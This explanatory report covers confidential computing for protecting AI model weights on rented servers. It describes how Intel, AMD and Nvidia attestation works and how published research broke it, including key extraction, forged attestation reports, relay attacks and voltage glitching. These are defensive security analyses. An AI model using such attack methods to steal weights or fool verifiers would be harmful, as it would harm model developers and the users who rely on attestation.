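# Trusting the chip vendor in confidential AI: Intel, AMD and Nvidia keys, firmware and attestation services, and how they have been broken

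## What confidential computing protects and whom its users still trust

Confidential computing is a set of techniques for running software on a computer without letting the computer's owner read or alter the data in use. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body of chip makers, cloud companies and software developers, defines it in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) as protecting data in use "by performing computation in a hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a part of a chip and its memory that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. "Attested" means that the chip can produce signed evidence of what it has loaded there. Mobile-phone companies first wrote TEEs into a standard in 2006, and the large server processors and some AI chips now include them.

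A company that has trained a language model (the developer) wants to offer it to customers but has no data centre, so it rents a server from a cloud company (the operator). The server has several GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in AI. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, are stored in a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model. The developer wants to run the model without letting the operator's staff, or anyone who breaks into the operator's systems, copy the weights. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda of July 2026, lists confidential computing among the safeguards that laboratories and governments could turn to as the threat of such theft grows. Confidential computing brings in a third party, the vendor (Intel, AMD or Nvidia), which designs the chip and holds its signing keys.

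### What the operator can normally read

With ordinary encryption, the developer can upload the weights as a file that nobody who copies the disk can read. But the processor can only compute with decrypted weights, which sit in the server's memory while the model runs. The operator controls that memory through the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical server into several virtual machines. According to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) by ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, a cloud company has unrestricted read access to the memory of the virtual machines it hosts. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) adds that a party with sufficient privileges can also read the customers' prompts, the generated text and the model's stored working state.

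Homomorphic encryption is a purely mathematical alternative that computes on data without decrypting it. The Consortium rates its speed as low, and the encryption alone does not show that the operator ran the right computation.

A TEE blocks the operator's access in hardware. The processor encrypts whatever the protected workload writes to memory, using a key that no software can obtain, and decrypts it when the workload reads it back. An administrator who dumps the memory gets only encrypted data. Access controls in the processor also block the hypervisor from entering the protected region. To rely on these protections, a developer must be able to tell a protected server from an ordinary one, which is the purpose of attestation.

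Intel's SGX protects part of a single program, in what Intel calls an enclave. Intel's newer TDX protects a whole virtual machine, called a confidential VM, and AMD's SEV-SNP does the same on AMD's server processors. Nvidia's GPU Confidential Computing extends the protected area from a confidential VM to the GPU. It blocks outside access to the GPU's protected memory and encrypts the traffic between the GPU and the processor. The weights pass through the main processor on their way to the GPU, so the developer needs TDX or SEV-SNP as well as Nvidia's product and therefore depends on two vendors.

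Protection also varies between parts of the machine. On the H100, the first GPU with full confidential computing, Nvidia leaves the GPU's own memory unencrypted because it sits inside the chip package, where a probe is hard to attach. Asad and Grunseid describe data on the later Blackwell GPUs as encrypted in GPU memory too, but they assumed the security guarantee holds and measured only its effect on performance. They lost about 1 to 3 percent of throughput when serving models with well-configured software, 10 to 13 percent when training, and 30 to 40 percent when serving with badly configured software.

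The industry does not promise absolute protection. The Consortium's stated goal is that attacking a TEE to read its contents should not be "economically or logically viable" for the machine's owner, and it concedes that states and some academic institutions may still find such an attack worthwhile. An operator whose server holds a very expensive model might too.

### From a factory secret to the key for the weights

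The developer sends the encrypted weights to the server and keeps the decryption key on its own system, a key broker, which releases the key only to a server that passes a check. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the general form of that check and includes protecting a machine-learning model as a use case. They wrote it for the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body behind most internet standards. The RFC uses the term "verifier" for the party that examines a machine's evidence. The developer can run its own verifier or rely on someone else's.

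The sequence starts in a factory, where each chip receives a secret. If the vendor generates the secret elsewhere and copies it in, the secret has to exist unencrypted at some point, and Birkholz and colleagues describe protections ranging from secure enclaves within silicon to a building with locked doors. A chip can instead generate its own secret. The vendor then has to make sure that it certifies the matching public key and not one that an attacker has substituted. In both cases the developer assumes, without being able to check, that the factory did this properly.

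The chip derives an attestation key from the factory secret and uses this private key to sign reports about itself. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, notes that the key changes with every update to the chip's trusted firmware. This lets a vendor recover from a flaw, because the repaired firmware signs with a new key that the flawed version should not be able to compute. The developer assumes that the flaw never exposed the deeper secret, from which an attacker could also derive the new key. Sakurai also points out that the vendor can certify the attestation key because it knows either the key or the secret behind it. Intel, AMD and Nvidia arrange their keys differently, but the developer always relies on the vendor not to forge a report.

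When the server starts, the hardware measures the code it loads by computing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. Code built permanently into the chip measures the first piece of firmware, which measures the next piece before starting it, and so on. Nothing checks the built-in code, so engineers call it and its key the root of trust. A mistake at any stage makes the later measurements unreliable. For a confidential VM, the processor also hashes the image that the operator's software has placed in memory. ANSSI warns that this hash does not cover memory pages the host adds after start-up, so the developer's initial code has to check everything it loads later.

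The verifier now sends the server a random number (a nonce), and the chip returns an attestation report containing the measurements, the firmware versions and the nonce, signed with the attestation key. Because the nonce is new, the operator cannot reuse an old report. Birkholz and colleagues note that the machine's state may still change immediately after it has signed. The report can also carry a public key that the confidential VM has just created, so that the developer can encrypt its reply to that VM alone. The signature relies on the assumption that nobody outside the chip has the attestation key, which has proved fragile.

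To check the signature, the verifier follows a chain of certificates from the attestation key's certificate, through one or more others, to the vendor's root certificate, which the verifier already has and accepts without further proof. The developer therefore assumes that the vendor has certified only genuine chips and that no one has stolen the vendor's signing keys.

A valid signature does not prove that a machine is safe, because a genuine chip may run firmware with a known vulnerability. The verifier therefore compares the report with reference values, the measurements and versions that count as good. The vendor publishes these values for its firmware, and the developer works them out for its own software. Many customers would rather not do the comparison themselves, and ANSSI calls the details tedious and error-prone. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI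 Factories* describes a design in which the verifier forwards evidence about specialised hardware to outside services, such as Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service or Intel Trust Authority. A developer who accepts that design relies on one company for the chip, the certificate, the reference values for its firmware and the verdict on the evidence.

If the verdict is favourable, the key broker sends the decryption key into the confidential VM, where software decrypts the weights. The developer cannot take the key back afterwards, so it has to do everything it can to protect the weights from the operator before the broker sends the key.

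### What the developer still has to trust

The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for a protection to hold. Confidential computing removes the host operating system, the hypervisor and the operator's administrators from the developer's TCB. The remaining TCB is smaller, but much of it is harder to inspect.

| Component | Who controls it | What could go wrong |
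|---|---|---|
| Chip design and manufacture | The vendor and its factories | A design flaw or an added circuit opens memory that should be closed |
| Factory key handling | The vendor and its suppliers | Someone keeps a copy of a chip's secret and signs in that chip's name |
| Secure processor firmware (the code on the small separate processor that holds the keys) | The vendor writes and signs it; the operator usually installs it | Altered firmware records false measurements or gives away keys |
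| Microcode (updatable code that controls how the processor carries out instructions) | The vendor writes and signs it; the operator usually installs it | Altered microcode changes what the protected program actually does |
| The vendor's signing keys | The vendor | A thief makes firmware that chips accept, or certificates that verifiers accept |
| Reference values | The vendor, for its firmware; the developer, for its own software | The verifier accepts a version with a known flaw |
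| Attestation service | The vendor, the operator, a third company or the developer | A false approval releases the decryption key |
| Code inside the TEE | The developer, often with parts from the operator | An ordinary bug leaks the weights while every report stays accurate |

The vendors do not claim to protect users from the vendors themselves. ANSSI distinguishes four attackers: another customer on the same server, a malicious administrator, someone with physical access to the machine, and the manufacturer or a member of its supply chain, including anyone with enough power to coerce a supplier. Confidential computing addresses the first two and explicitly excludes the others from its scope. ANSSI says that the developer, in principle, need not trust the cloud company, but only assuming that company "does not collude with the Manufacturer". The Consortium likewise excludes attacks during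 chip manufacture and during the generation or injection of keys.

The Consortium counts basic physical attacks as in scope, including listening in on the connection between processor and memory, and excludes only long or invasive work on the chip itself. Intel and AMD, however, treat listening in on memory as out of scope, so a developer who had read only the Consortium's definition would expect more protection than the two companies offer.

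Outsiders have few ways to check any of this. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes the H100 generation's system as proprietary, with no public specification, and the researchers had to piece together how it works from scattered sources. ANSSI found that none of the main platforms had been evaluated under Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying security products, and that no evaluation profile existed for this kind of remote execution. Trust in the vendor's part of the TCB therefore rests on the vendor's documentation and whatever independent researchers find.

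Users still have to trust the cloud operator to some extent. It can switch the server off, which no TEE can prevent. Cloud companies also often put their own code inside the confidential VM, such as the firmware that starts it, and in October 2025 ANSSI judged it impossible to attest every step of the start-up on the confidential VMs then available. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes the cloud versions of confidential computing as essentially joint products of hardware vendors and cloud operators. The vendors exclude physical attacks from their threat models, so someone has to guard the building. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) observes that customers leave this to a cloud company they trust, although nothing in an attestation report identifies the company running the machine.

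### Three ways to lose the weights

An attacker can read secrets out of a working TEE, get a verifier to accept a false attestation report, or present a true report that belongs to the wrong machine. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) did all three in *TEE.fail* with equipment costing under $1,000. The main device sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the traffic.

The researchers attacked Secret Network, a blockchain system that runs confidential programs in SGX enclaves, by extracting a private key directly from an enclave and using it to obtain the network's master key. They did not need to deceive a verifier. In the equivalent attack on the developer, an operator lets the weights arrive in a real confidential VM, with a real attestation report, and then extracts them.

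Chuang and colleagues copied a key from an Intel machine that Intel's checks still rated as fully up to date, which let them sign false reports for software running outside a TEE. An operator with such a key could start an ordinary virtual machine and sign a report describing a confidential VM running exactly the developer's software. The key broker would check the signature, find the measurements correct and send the decryption key to the ordinary machine, whose memory the operator can read.

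The oldest of these problems is a true report from the wrong machine. Parno's *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* described it in 2008 for the TPM, a small security chip in personal computers, and named it the cuckoo attack. Malware on the user's computer forwards the verifier's requests to a second computer, which the attacker physically holds, and passes back that computer's genuine replies. The manufacturer's certificate shows that a real TPM signed them, but not that the TPM is in the user's computer. Parno considered detecting the forwarding by timing the replies. But the TPMs of the day needed half a second or more to identify themselves, and a signal at the speed of light could go round the earth about four times while an average one signed, so the added delay would be hard to notice.

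Cloud servers have the same problem. Chuang and colleagues presented an Nvidia report from a GPU in a different computer as their own, and passed the check while their workload ran unprotected. An online service can fail in the same way even when nobody has copied a key from a chip. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) analyses a case in which a customer's connection has a valid identity and valid attestation evidence, but the two belong to different endpoints. The attacker's machine reads the customer's request and relays it to the genuine service, so the customer gets the expected answer and has no reason for suspicion. The verifier has to establish that the evidence comes from the machine taking part in the connection, a requirement that *PRA-TLS* (2026) builds into its design. Encrypting the reply to a key inside the report largely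 meets this requirement, but it does not help against an attacker who holds the genuine machine and can break it open.

A copied attestation key does more damage than a single secret read from a TEE, because whoever holds it can forge reports about any code on any computer. A key from one compromised chip is enough. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post, describes a result of an earlier attack called WireTap. Researchers who had copied an SGX signing key used a forged report to join Secret Network's test network and received the secret seed that its members share, without breaking into the machines that held it.

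The difference is smaller for the developer's own weights than this suggests, because a leak can't be undone, however it happened. But an operator with a copied key could also steal the developer's next model, other companies' models and the prompts of people who checked the attestation before typing, and each victim's records would show a successful check.

The damage is limited if the stolen key belongs to one chip. The vendor can revoke the key once somebody discovers and reports the theft, though Sakurai warns that this may take time. A verifier can also accept only chips on a list. The vendor's certificate ties each attestation key to its chip, so a key copied from an unlisted chip can't be used to forge a report from a listed one. Neither remedy helps much if the thief has a key that the vendor uses to certify or derive the keys of many chips.

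## Intel SGX: attestation keys extracted between 2018 and 2024

Between 2018 and 2022, researchers repeatedly extracted attestation keys from Intel processors using only software, and Intel responded by giving the affected machines new keys. In 2024, a researcher announced that he had obtained the underlying secrets those keys depend on. Intel cannot replace these secrets.

These cases all concern SGX, but a developer who rents a confidential VM with TDX relies on the same root certificate and recovery procedure. Intel is now retiring SGX. LeMagIT's *Processeurs* (2026) reports that the Xeon 7 will be the last processor to include it, and *Конец эпохи SGX* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Intel promises security updates until the early 2030s.

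### From the fuses to a signed quote

During manufacture, Intel burns two secret keys into each SGX processor's fuses, tiny components that nobody can reset. The chip uses the root provisioning key to identify itself to Intel, which keeps a copy so that it can derive the same keys and recognise the chip. The chip uses the root sealing key to encrypt data that enclaves store on disk. Intel says that it generates this key at random and removes all traces of it from its own systems after burning it in, but users cannot verify this.

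Software cannot read the fuses. An enclave can only get keys that the processor derives from the fuses and the enclave's identity, so one company's enclave does not receive another's keys. Intel wrote several enclaves itself for tasks too complicated to build into hardware. One of them, the quoting enclave, holds the attestation key and signs attestation reports, which Intel calls quotes.

*TEE* (Anati, 2016), by an Intel engineer, describes how a new machine obtained its attestation key under Intel's first scheme, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID). An Intel enclave signed a certificate with a key derived from the root provisioning key. A second enclave, the provisioning enclave, used that certificate to show Intel's provisioning server that it was running on a genuine chip. It then joined the machine to a group and obtained a private attestation key through a protocol that kept the key hidden even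 from Intel. The provisioning enclave encrypted the attestation key with a sealing key and stored it on the machine's ordinary disk, where the quoting enclave could fetch and decrypt it to sign each quote.

EPID uses group signatures. Every machine in a group has its own private key, but a single public key verifies all their signatures, so a valid signature shows that some member signed without showing which one. Intel chose this for privacy, because consumer laptops had SGX and an online service could have used an ordinary signing key to recognise the same laptop each time it returned. Intel grouped machines by processor type and firmware level, and a group could contain millions. To check a quote, a developer had to send it to Intel's online attestation service.

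The newer scheme, Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), is not anonymous. Each machine has a provisioning certification key, which Intel's *SGX PCK Certificate CRL Spec 1.4* defines as unique to the processor or platform and to its current TCB. Intel issues a certificate for the public half, and the machine uses the private half to certify its attestation key. A verifier that has Intel's certificates, revocation lists and list of current firmware versions can check the chain without sending the quote to Intel.

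Intel wrote in 2022 that data-centre customers had moved from EPID to DCAP because it gave them more control and made them less dependent on Intel's infrastructure. Intel's large server processors have supported only DCAP since the Ice Lake generation, and Intel closed the EPID service on 2 April 2025. TDX also uses the DCAP certificate chain (Intel, *Infrastructure Setup*), whose root certificate is still named "Intel SGX Root CA" (Beekman 2025, *Act now*). Customers no longer have to ask Intel to verify each quote, but Intel still signs the certificates and decides which versions count as safe.

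### Foreshadow: one stolen key for millions of machines

Modern processors save time by running instructions before checking whether the program needs them and is allowed to read the data. If either check fails, the processor discards the result, but the discarded work can still leave a trace in the cache, a small fast memory inside the processor. An attacker can find the trace by timing later reads. Meltdown, a flaw disclosed in January 2018, leaked the operating system's data this way. It did not work against SGX because the processor returned a dummy value for any outside read of enclave memory.

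*Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) bypassed the dummy value that SGX returns when outside code tries to read an enclave. SGX encrypts enclave data in the server's main memory, but the cache holds it unencrypted. If an ordinary memory check failed first, the processor never reached the SGX check, and the work it had begun ahead of the checks used the real data from the cache. The attack worked even if the enclave had no bugs and was not running. An attacker who controlled the operating system could copy everything in the enclave, and a simpler form of the attack needed only an ordinary program on the same machine.

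The quoting enclave was as exposed to Foreshadow as any other enclave. *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how the researchers extracted the quoting enclave's sealing key and used it to decrypt the attestation key stored on disk. They then signed quotes for software they controlled outside SGX, and Intel's attestation service approved the quotes. Intel's specialists had written the quoting enclave to erase sensitive data as early as possible, but this did not protect it from the flaw in the processor.

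Group signatures made the theft much more serious because a verifier could confirm that a signature came from the group, but not whether a genuine laptop or the thief had produced it. Nor could it tell whether a thousand quotes came from a thousand machines or from one stolen key. Van Bulck and colleagues wrote that the extracted keys "affect millions of devices". The theft did not open the enclaves on those other devices, but until Intel revoked the key, a verifier had no good reason to believe their quotes over the thief's. The attack leaves no trace in ordinary logs, so Intel may never learn that it needs to revoke a key. Under DCAP, a verifier can at least see which machine's certificate supports a quote and refuse that machine.

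Van Bulck's group at KU Leuven notified Intel on 3 January 2018, and a second team that had found the flaw independently notified Intel on 23 January. The two teams published together in August. The fix required new microcode and changes to operating systems and hypervisors. By 2020 Intel had revoked the extracted keys. While investigating the reports, Intel also found that related attacks could let one virtual machine read data from another or from the hypervisor. Cloud customers who had never used SGX were therefore exposed to the same underlying flaw, though they had not been relying on a signed assurance that the operator could not read their data.

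### SGAxe: a key from a fully updated machine

After Foreshadow, researchers found further leaks from buffers inside Intel processors, and Intel told operating system makers to overwrite those buffers at the right moments. *CacheOut* (van Schaik, Minkin and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker could push a victim's data out of the cache and into a buffer after the overwriting, then read it from there. Unlike earlier buffer attacks, this one let the attacker choose which data to take. A follow-up attack, SGAxe, used this method on the quoting enclave and recovered its attestation key from a fully updated machine that Intel rated as trusted. Intel based the rating on which updates the machine had, and none of the updates it required at the time would have stopped this leak.

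The researchers then set up a Twitter bot that signed a quote for anyone who sent it a message, including people without an SGX machine. It signed more than a hundred quotes in two hours. Van Schaik and colleagues knew of no malicious use of either attack, but thought a victim would be very unlikely to find traces of one.

The Hacker News (2020) reported that Intel sent computer manufacturers microcode against CacheOut in January 2020, and that users received it later through updates to the BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer. The researchers published SGAxe in June, and Intel's service kept accepting the key they had extracted for about another month. On those dates, Intel rejected the key roughly half a year after it first sent out the fix. Intel could not easily have acted sooner, because rejecting old microcode would also have shut out every user whose manufacturer had not yet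 delivered the update.

### A Blu-ray player and a blockchain

A company that relies on attestation can also accept machines that Intel warns against. CyberLink's PowerDVD plays ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs and relies on SGX to hide the disc decryption keys from the computer's owner. Requiring viewers to install BIOS updates was impractical, so CyberLink let the program play discs on machines that Intel rated out of date. In 2022 the SGX.Fail study (*How Stuff Gets eXposed*) ran PowerDVD on such a machine and extracted the machine's attestation keys. These keys made it possible to study how PowerDVD's enclave obtained its disc keys, which the study also extracted.

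Intel had published fixes for the flaws, but a person attacking PowerDVD owns the computer and can choose not to install them. A cloud operator who wants to steal a customer's model can do the same.

The SGX.Fail researchers also broke Secret Network, before Chuang and colleagues did. They used a single vulnerable machine to extract the seed that all the network's servers share, and could then decrypt its private transactions, including old ones. The processor flaw was already public, but Intel's attestation service had not yet begun to reject machines without the fix. Moving everyone to a new seed would protect only later transactions. An AI developer who sends the same weights to a thousand servers has a similar problem, since an attacker needs to break only one of them.

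In a notice to developers, Intel also postponed the date when its EPID service could start rejecting machines that lacked the first package of updates from 2022. It cited feedback from partners and unresolved faults in some of the affected products, and aimed for 18 April 2023 at the latest.

### How a higher version number restores trust

Intel repairs this kind of damage through TCB recovery, which depends on a security version number. Intel raises the number when it releases a security fix. Call the secret in the fuses R and the version number v. In simplified form, the processor derives its keys as

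K(v) = F(R, v)

where F is a one-way function. The processor can easily compute K(v) from R, but nobody can work back from K(v) to R. Anati explains that software at version v can obtain the sealing keys for v and for earlier versions, so that it can still decrypt data it stored before an update. It cannot obtain the keys for later versions.

Suppose an attacker uses a leak like Foreshadow on a machine at version 5. Intel closes the leak with a microcode update numbered version 6. When the operator installs it, the processor derives K(6), which is different from K(5), and the machine creates a new attestation key. Under EPID, the machine had to register the new key with Intel's provisioning server. Under DCAP, it needs a new certificate from Intel recording that it is at version 6. Intel then publishes a new list that marks version 5 as out of date.

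The attacker still has K(5) and the old attestation key but cannot use either to compute K(6). A verifier that uses Intel's new list will identify any quote signed with the old key as version 5 and reject it. If the operator reinstalls the old microcode to reopen the leak, the processor derives the old keys again, and the verifier rejects quotes signed with those too.

Recovery works after a software leak because the leak exposed derived keys but not the fused secret R. In Foreshadow and SGAxe, the attackers read what the quoting enclave had in the cache or in a buffer, but only the key-derivation hardware can use R directly. The new version must also close the leak completely, or the attacker can take K(6) in the same way. Recovery does not protect weights that the developer sent to the machine at version 5.

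A thief who knows R can compute K(6), K(7) and the key for every later version without the chip, so raising the version number no longer helps. The only remedy left is to stop accepting the chip, because R is in the fuses and Intel can't change it.

### The fused secrets of Gemini Lake

On 26 August 2024, Mark Ermolov, a researcher at the Russian security company Positive Technologies, announced that he had extracted the root provisioning key from an Intel processor and also had the root sealing key. He described the two together as the root of trust for SGX. He and his colleagues had spent years studying Intel's internal debugging functions, which normally only approved hardware developers can access.

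Intel (2024) replied three days later that the researchers had physical access to a machine that lacked current mitigations, and that its manufacturer had not locked the firmware settings as Intel recommends. It said they had used flaws dating back as far as 2017. Those flaws gave access to Intel's internal debugging mode on four families of low-power chips, of which only Gemini Lake and its successor, Gemini Lake Refresh, support SGX. Intel also said that TDX was not affected, that the extracted key was itself encrypted, and that even after decryption the key "would only apply to the individual system under attack".

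Lauverjat, in *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?*, accepted that answer but explained what protection remained. His company, Mithril Security, had built an AI service on SGX and so had an interest in its reputation. The processor encrypts its fused secrets, which are unique to each chip, with a global wrapping key that Intel builds into the circuitry. Every chip made from the same mask, the template for printing the circuit, contains the same wrapping key. Lauverjat judged the 2024 result unusable without that key, and reading it from the circuit would have been extremely expensive. He thought a software flaw that exposed the key was a more realistic danger. He also noted that the loss was permanent because Intel cannot replace fused secrets.

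In March 2025 Positive Technologies reported the extraction of another key from Intel's protected key storage, and Intel repeated in *Fuse Encryption Key* (2025) that its assessment had not changed. On 31 March 2026, Ermolov wrote that he had extracted the global wrapping key from a Gemini Lake machine. Intel (2026) confirmed that this key decrypts the chip-specific SGX key. With both keys, an attacker who holds a Gemini Lake chip could recover its R and forge its quotes at any version. The wrapping key alone is not enough to compromise other people's chips, because the attacker must still extract the encrypted secret from each one.

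Ermolov made the announcement on social media, and Intel continued to call it a claim but also assigned the problem a vulnerability number. In an advisory that Intel (2022) first issued for a related flaw and revised on 8 April 2026, it rated the new problem medium in severity, largely because an attack needs physical access and special knowledge. It also rated the impact on the confidentiality and integrity of systems beyond the compromised one as high. This rating reflects the effect of a forged quote better than Intel's 2024 remark about a single machine does, because a forged quote harms whoever trusts it.

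Intel said it would provide no mitigations for these chips beyond its existing guidance to manufacturers and users. Lauverjat had expected Intel to revoke fully compromised processors through its attestation system, so that customers would not have to do anything. On its developer forum, Intel announced only "informational changes" to the attestation data for the older Gemini Lake version, which added a reference to the advisory. Intel's general rule is that processors past the end of their servicing lifetime eventually stop receiving positive attestation results. The older version had left what Intel calls baseline servicing, but the newer version still appears among the supported processors in Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*.

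The practical danger to AI services is small, since nobody serves a large model from a processor made for cheap laptops. A verifier that accepts SGX quotes from any Intel processor should still exclude the Gemini Lake family. The case matters more because Intel can't repair the affected chips, and a comparable discovery in a Xeon would leave server owners with hardware that no update could make trustworthy again. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* recounts how researchers took signing keys from Intel servers through the memory bus in 2025. The same limit applies in part to those keys, because an attacker with the same access can copy the replacement key too.

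### Twelve months before the default check changes

Even when recovery can work, it protects nobody until verifiers reject the old version. Intel allows a grace period because rejecting that version immediately could deny service to a large share of a company's users, whose machines would count as out of date. Beekman, whose company Fortanix sells confidential computing software, traced how the period grew from a maximum of six weeks to a year. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* gives the dates for the three latest recoveries.

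| Intel publishes the new rules | The old rules remain valid |
|---|---|
| Before March 2024 | For at most 6 weeks |
| 12 March 2024 | For up to 6 months |
| 12 November 2024 | For 12 months |
| 13 May 2025 | Until 13 May 2026 |
| 12 August 2025 | Until 12 August 2026 |
| 10 February 2026 (TDX only) | Until 10 February 2027 |

A verifier can get Intel's new rules on the day of disclosure by choosing the "early" setting. The default is the "standard" setting, which is a year behind. In December 2026, a verifier on the default setting still accepts TDX machines that lack the fixes Intel published for flaws disclosed that February. An operator who wanted a customer's weights could deliberately leave a server unpatched, exploit a published flaw and still pass the check.

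Until April 2025, choosing the stricter setting did not fully solve the problem. Intel had signed both the old and the new rules, and both were valid. Beekman explains that a verifier relying only on Intel's root certificate could not tell which it had received. Data centres often keep local copies of Intel's rules, and Intel says the easiest way for their owners to create a grace period is to delay updating those copies. The operator could therefore influence how strict the check was, even though the check is supposed to keep the operator honest. After Fortanix raised the issue in September 2024, Intel began to publish signed numbers that identify the newest rules. A verifier benefits only if it compares those numbers itself.

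Revocation lists go out of date in the same way. When Intel revoked a key that the TEE.fail researchers had used to sign false quotes, it warned that a verifier with a cached copy of the old list would still accept those quotes.

Strict checking also has a drawback, because a developer who adopts the new rules immediately may find that most of the servers it rents fail the check until the operator installs the update and, in some cases, restarts them. In *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, Intel forum moderator Scott_R_Intel describes a middle course in which the verifier specifies which recovery to enforce. For a chatbot that handles routine questions, delaying the new rules by a few weeks may be reasonable to keep the service running. A developer about to release the key to its weights has less reason to wait, because the operator needs only one successful check to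 get the weights.

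## AMD's Secure Processor: the 2019 firmware flaw and the 2021 voltage attack

Intel's quoting enclave runs on the same cores as the operator's software, which let Foreshadow reach its key. AMD keeps the equivalent key on a separate small processor. A research group at the Technical University of Berlin still extracted AMD's keys twice, in 2019 through a flaw in the firmware and in 2021 by disturbing the chip's power supply. The second attack also exposed a chip secret that AMD uses to derive its newer keys and can't replace in chips it has already sold.

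### A separate processor for the keys

AMD introduced the Secure Processor in 2013 as the Platform Security Processor (PSP). It is an Arm core inside the main chip, with its own memory, and it starts running as soon as the chip has power. On servers it manages Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), AMD's technology for confidential VMs, whose current version is SEV-SNP. The Secure Processor creates a memory encryption key for each VM, measures the VM at launch and signs attestation reports. The hypervisor still controls when a VM runs, but it needs the Secure Processor to start the VM or move it to another server, and it never receives the encryption key.

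The Secure Processor can also decrypt a VM's memory at the hypervisor's request, for debugging. The firmware blocks this unless the customer allowed debugging at launch. Only the firmware enforces this rule, so anyone who can run altered firmware on the Secure Processor can read the VM's memory.

The firmware is stored in a flash chip on the motherboard, where the operator can overwrite it, so AMD relies on signatures to keep altered firmware out. The Secure Processor first runs code from read-only memory (ROM), which nobody can change after manufacture. This code loads an AMD public key from the flash chip and compares the key's hash with a hash in the ROM. If the hashes match, the code uses the key to check the signature on a small operating system, which then checks and loads the SEV firmware.

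A customer checks an attestation report by following a chain of certificates. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), the AMD Root Key certifies an intermediate key, the AMD SEV Key, which certifies the individual chip's key. AMD uses separate root keys for Milan, Genoa and Turin, the Epyc server processors built on its Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 designs.

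### Why the 2019 update did not undo the damage

In the first version of SEV, the firmware computed each chip's Chip Endorsement Key only from a secret in the fuses, so the key could never change. Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019), in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, studied this design on Naples, the first Epyc generation, which uses Zen 1. They found a flaw in how the Secure Processor's operating system checked signatures, which let them load altered SEV firmware. This firmware could read all of the Secure Processor's memory, including the endorsement key. They copied the keys of three Epyc chips and published a signature that anyone could verify with a certificate from AMD.

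Some motherboard makers' update tools accepted altered firmware images, so an attacker with administrator access could install one remotely, without opening the server.

AMD confirmed the flaw and released corrected firmware. But the old firmware still had a valid AMD signature and the chips accepted it, so an operator could reinstall it and exploit the flaw again. AMD told the researchers that it could change a fuse setting through an update, after which chips would accept only firmware signed with a different key. Buhren and colleagues looked at ten firmware images from five motherboard makers and found no evidence that AMD had done this.

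Blocking the old firmware would not have been enough. A key copied before the update stayed valid because it did not depend on the firmware version. A thief with the key could put any version number in a report, so the customer could not tell which firmware had produced it.

A copied key also worked against servers without the firmware flaw. SEV lets an operator move a running VM to another server. The first server's Secure Processor checks the second server's certificates, then encrypts the VM's memory for it. An administrator with a copied endorsement key could pose as the second server and decrypt that memory. The attack required the customer to have allowed such moves, but Buhren and colleagues thought most would, because cloud companies move VMs to balance load and cope with failures.

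They also pointed out that a cloud company might cheat just to save money. It could charge customers for SEV but leave it switched off and merge identical pages of memory from different VMs, which is impossible when each VM's memory has its own encryption key.

### Keys that change with the firmware

Buhren and colleagues proposed deriving the endorsement key from the firmware versions as well as the chip secret. AMD adopted a similar scheme in SEV-SNP, which first appeared in Milan, and called the key the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). AMD did not publish how the chip computes the VCEK, but Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, worked it out from the firmware.

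Firmware versions run from 0 to 255. Call the secret value that the ROM code starts with s(255), and let H be SHA-384, a standard hash function. For firmware version v, the ROM code computes

s(v) = H(H(…H(s(255))…)), with 255 − v applications of H.

The chip hashes the secret 250 times for version 5 and 249 times for version 6. Firmware at version 6 can hash its value once more to get the value for version 5, but firmware at version 5 can't compute the value for version 6 because the hash is one-way, like the function Intel uses. The chip repeats the process with the version numbers of the SEV firmware and the microcode, then derives the signing key from the final value.

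AMD's key server creates certificates on request, and each request must include the chip's identity and firmware versions. As on Intel's chips, an operator who reinstalls vulnerable firmware gets only the old version's key, which a strict customer rejects. This closes the gap that Buhren and colleagues found in 2019. The protection now depends on the ROM code, which must never release s(255) and must run only firmware whose version number AMD has signed.

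### A fault in code that AMD cannot change

A processor works reliably only within a certain range of supply voltages. A large drop in voltage makes it crash, but a very short one can make it skip an instruction or get a single bit wrong and then carry on. Deliberately causing such errors is called voltage glitching, and electromagnetic pulses and lasers can have similar effects. The attacker tries to cause the error just as a program decides something, such as whether a signature is valid.

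Most faults are useless to an attacker. In slides for a Black Hat Europe talk on the attack, Buhren and Jacob (2021) give the example of a password check, where a fault may crash the system, lock it or produce an error, and only one outcome lets the attacker in. A good target therefore has to allow a great many attempts.

Buhren and Krachenfels targeted the ROM code's check of AMD's public key. The check happens right after power-on, so when an attempt failed they could reset the machine and try again without starting a VM. If the ROM code accepted their key in place of AMD's, the Secure Processor would use it to verify the firmware it loaded next, so they could sign and run their own firmware. The fault made correct code give the wrong result, so they did not need to find a bug. AMD could not fix the weakness with an update because the code is in ROM.

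The equipment cost about $42, of which $30 was for a microcontroller and $12 for a device that writes to flash chips. The microcontroller is small enough to fit inside a standard server case. The attack worked on all three Epyc processors the researchers tested, one from each generation then on the market.

| Design | Successes in all attempts | Success rate after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Zen 1 | 144 of 110,382 | 0.197% |
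| Zen 2 | 17 of 15,459 | 0.173% |
| Zen 3 | 170 of 486,695 | 0.129% |

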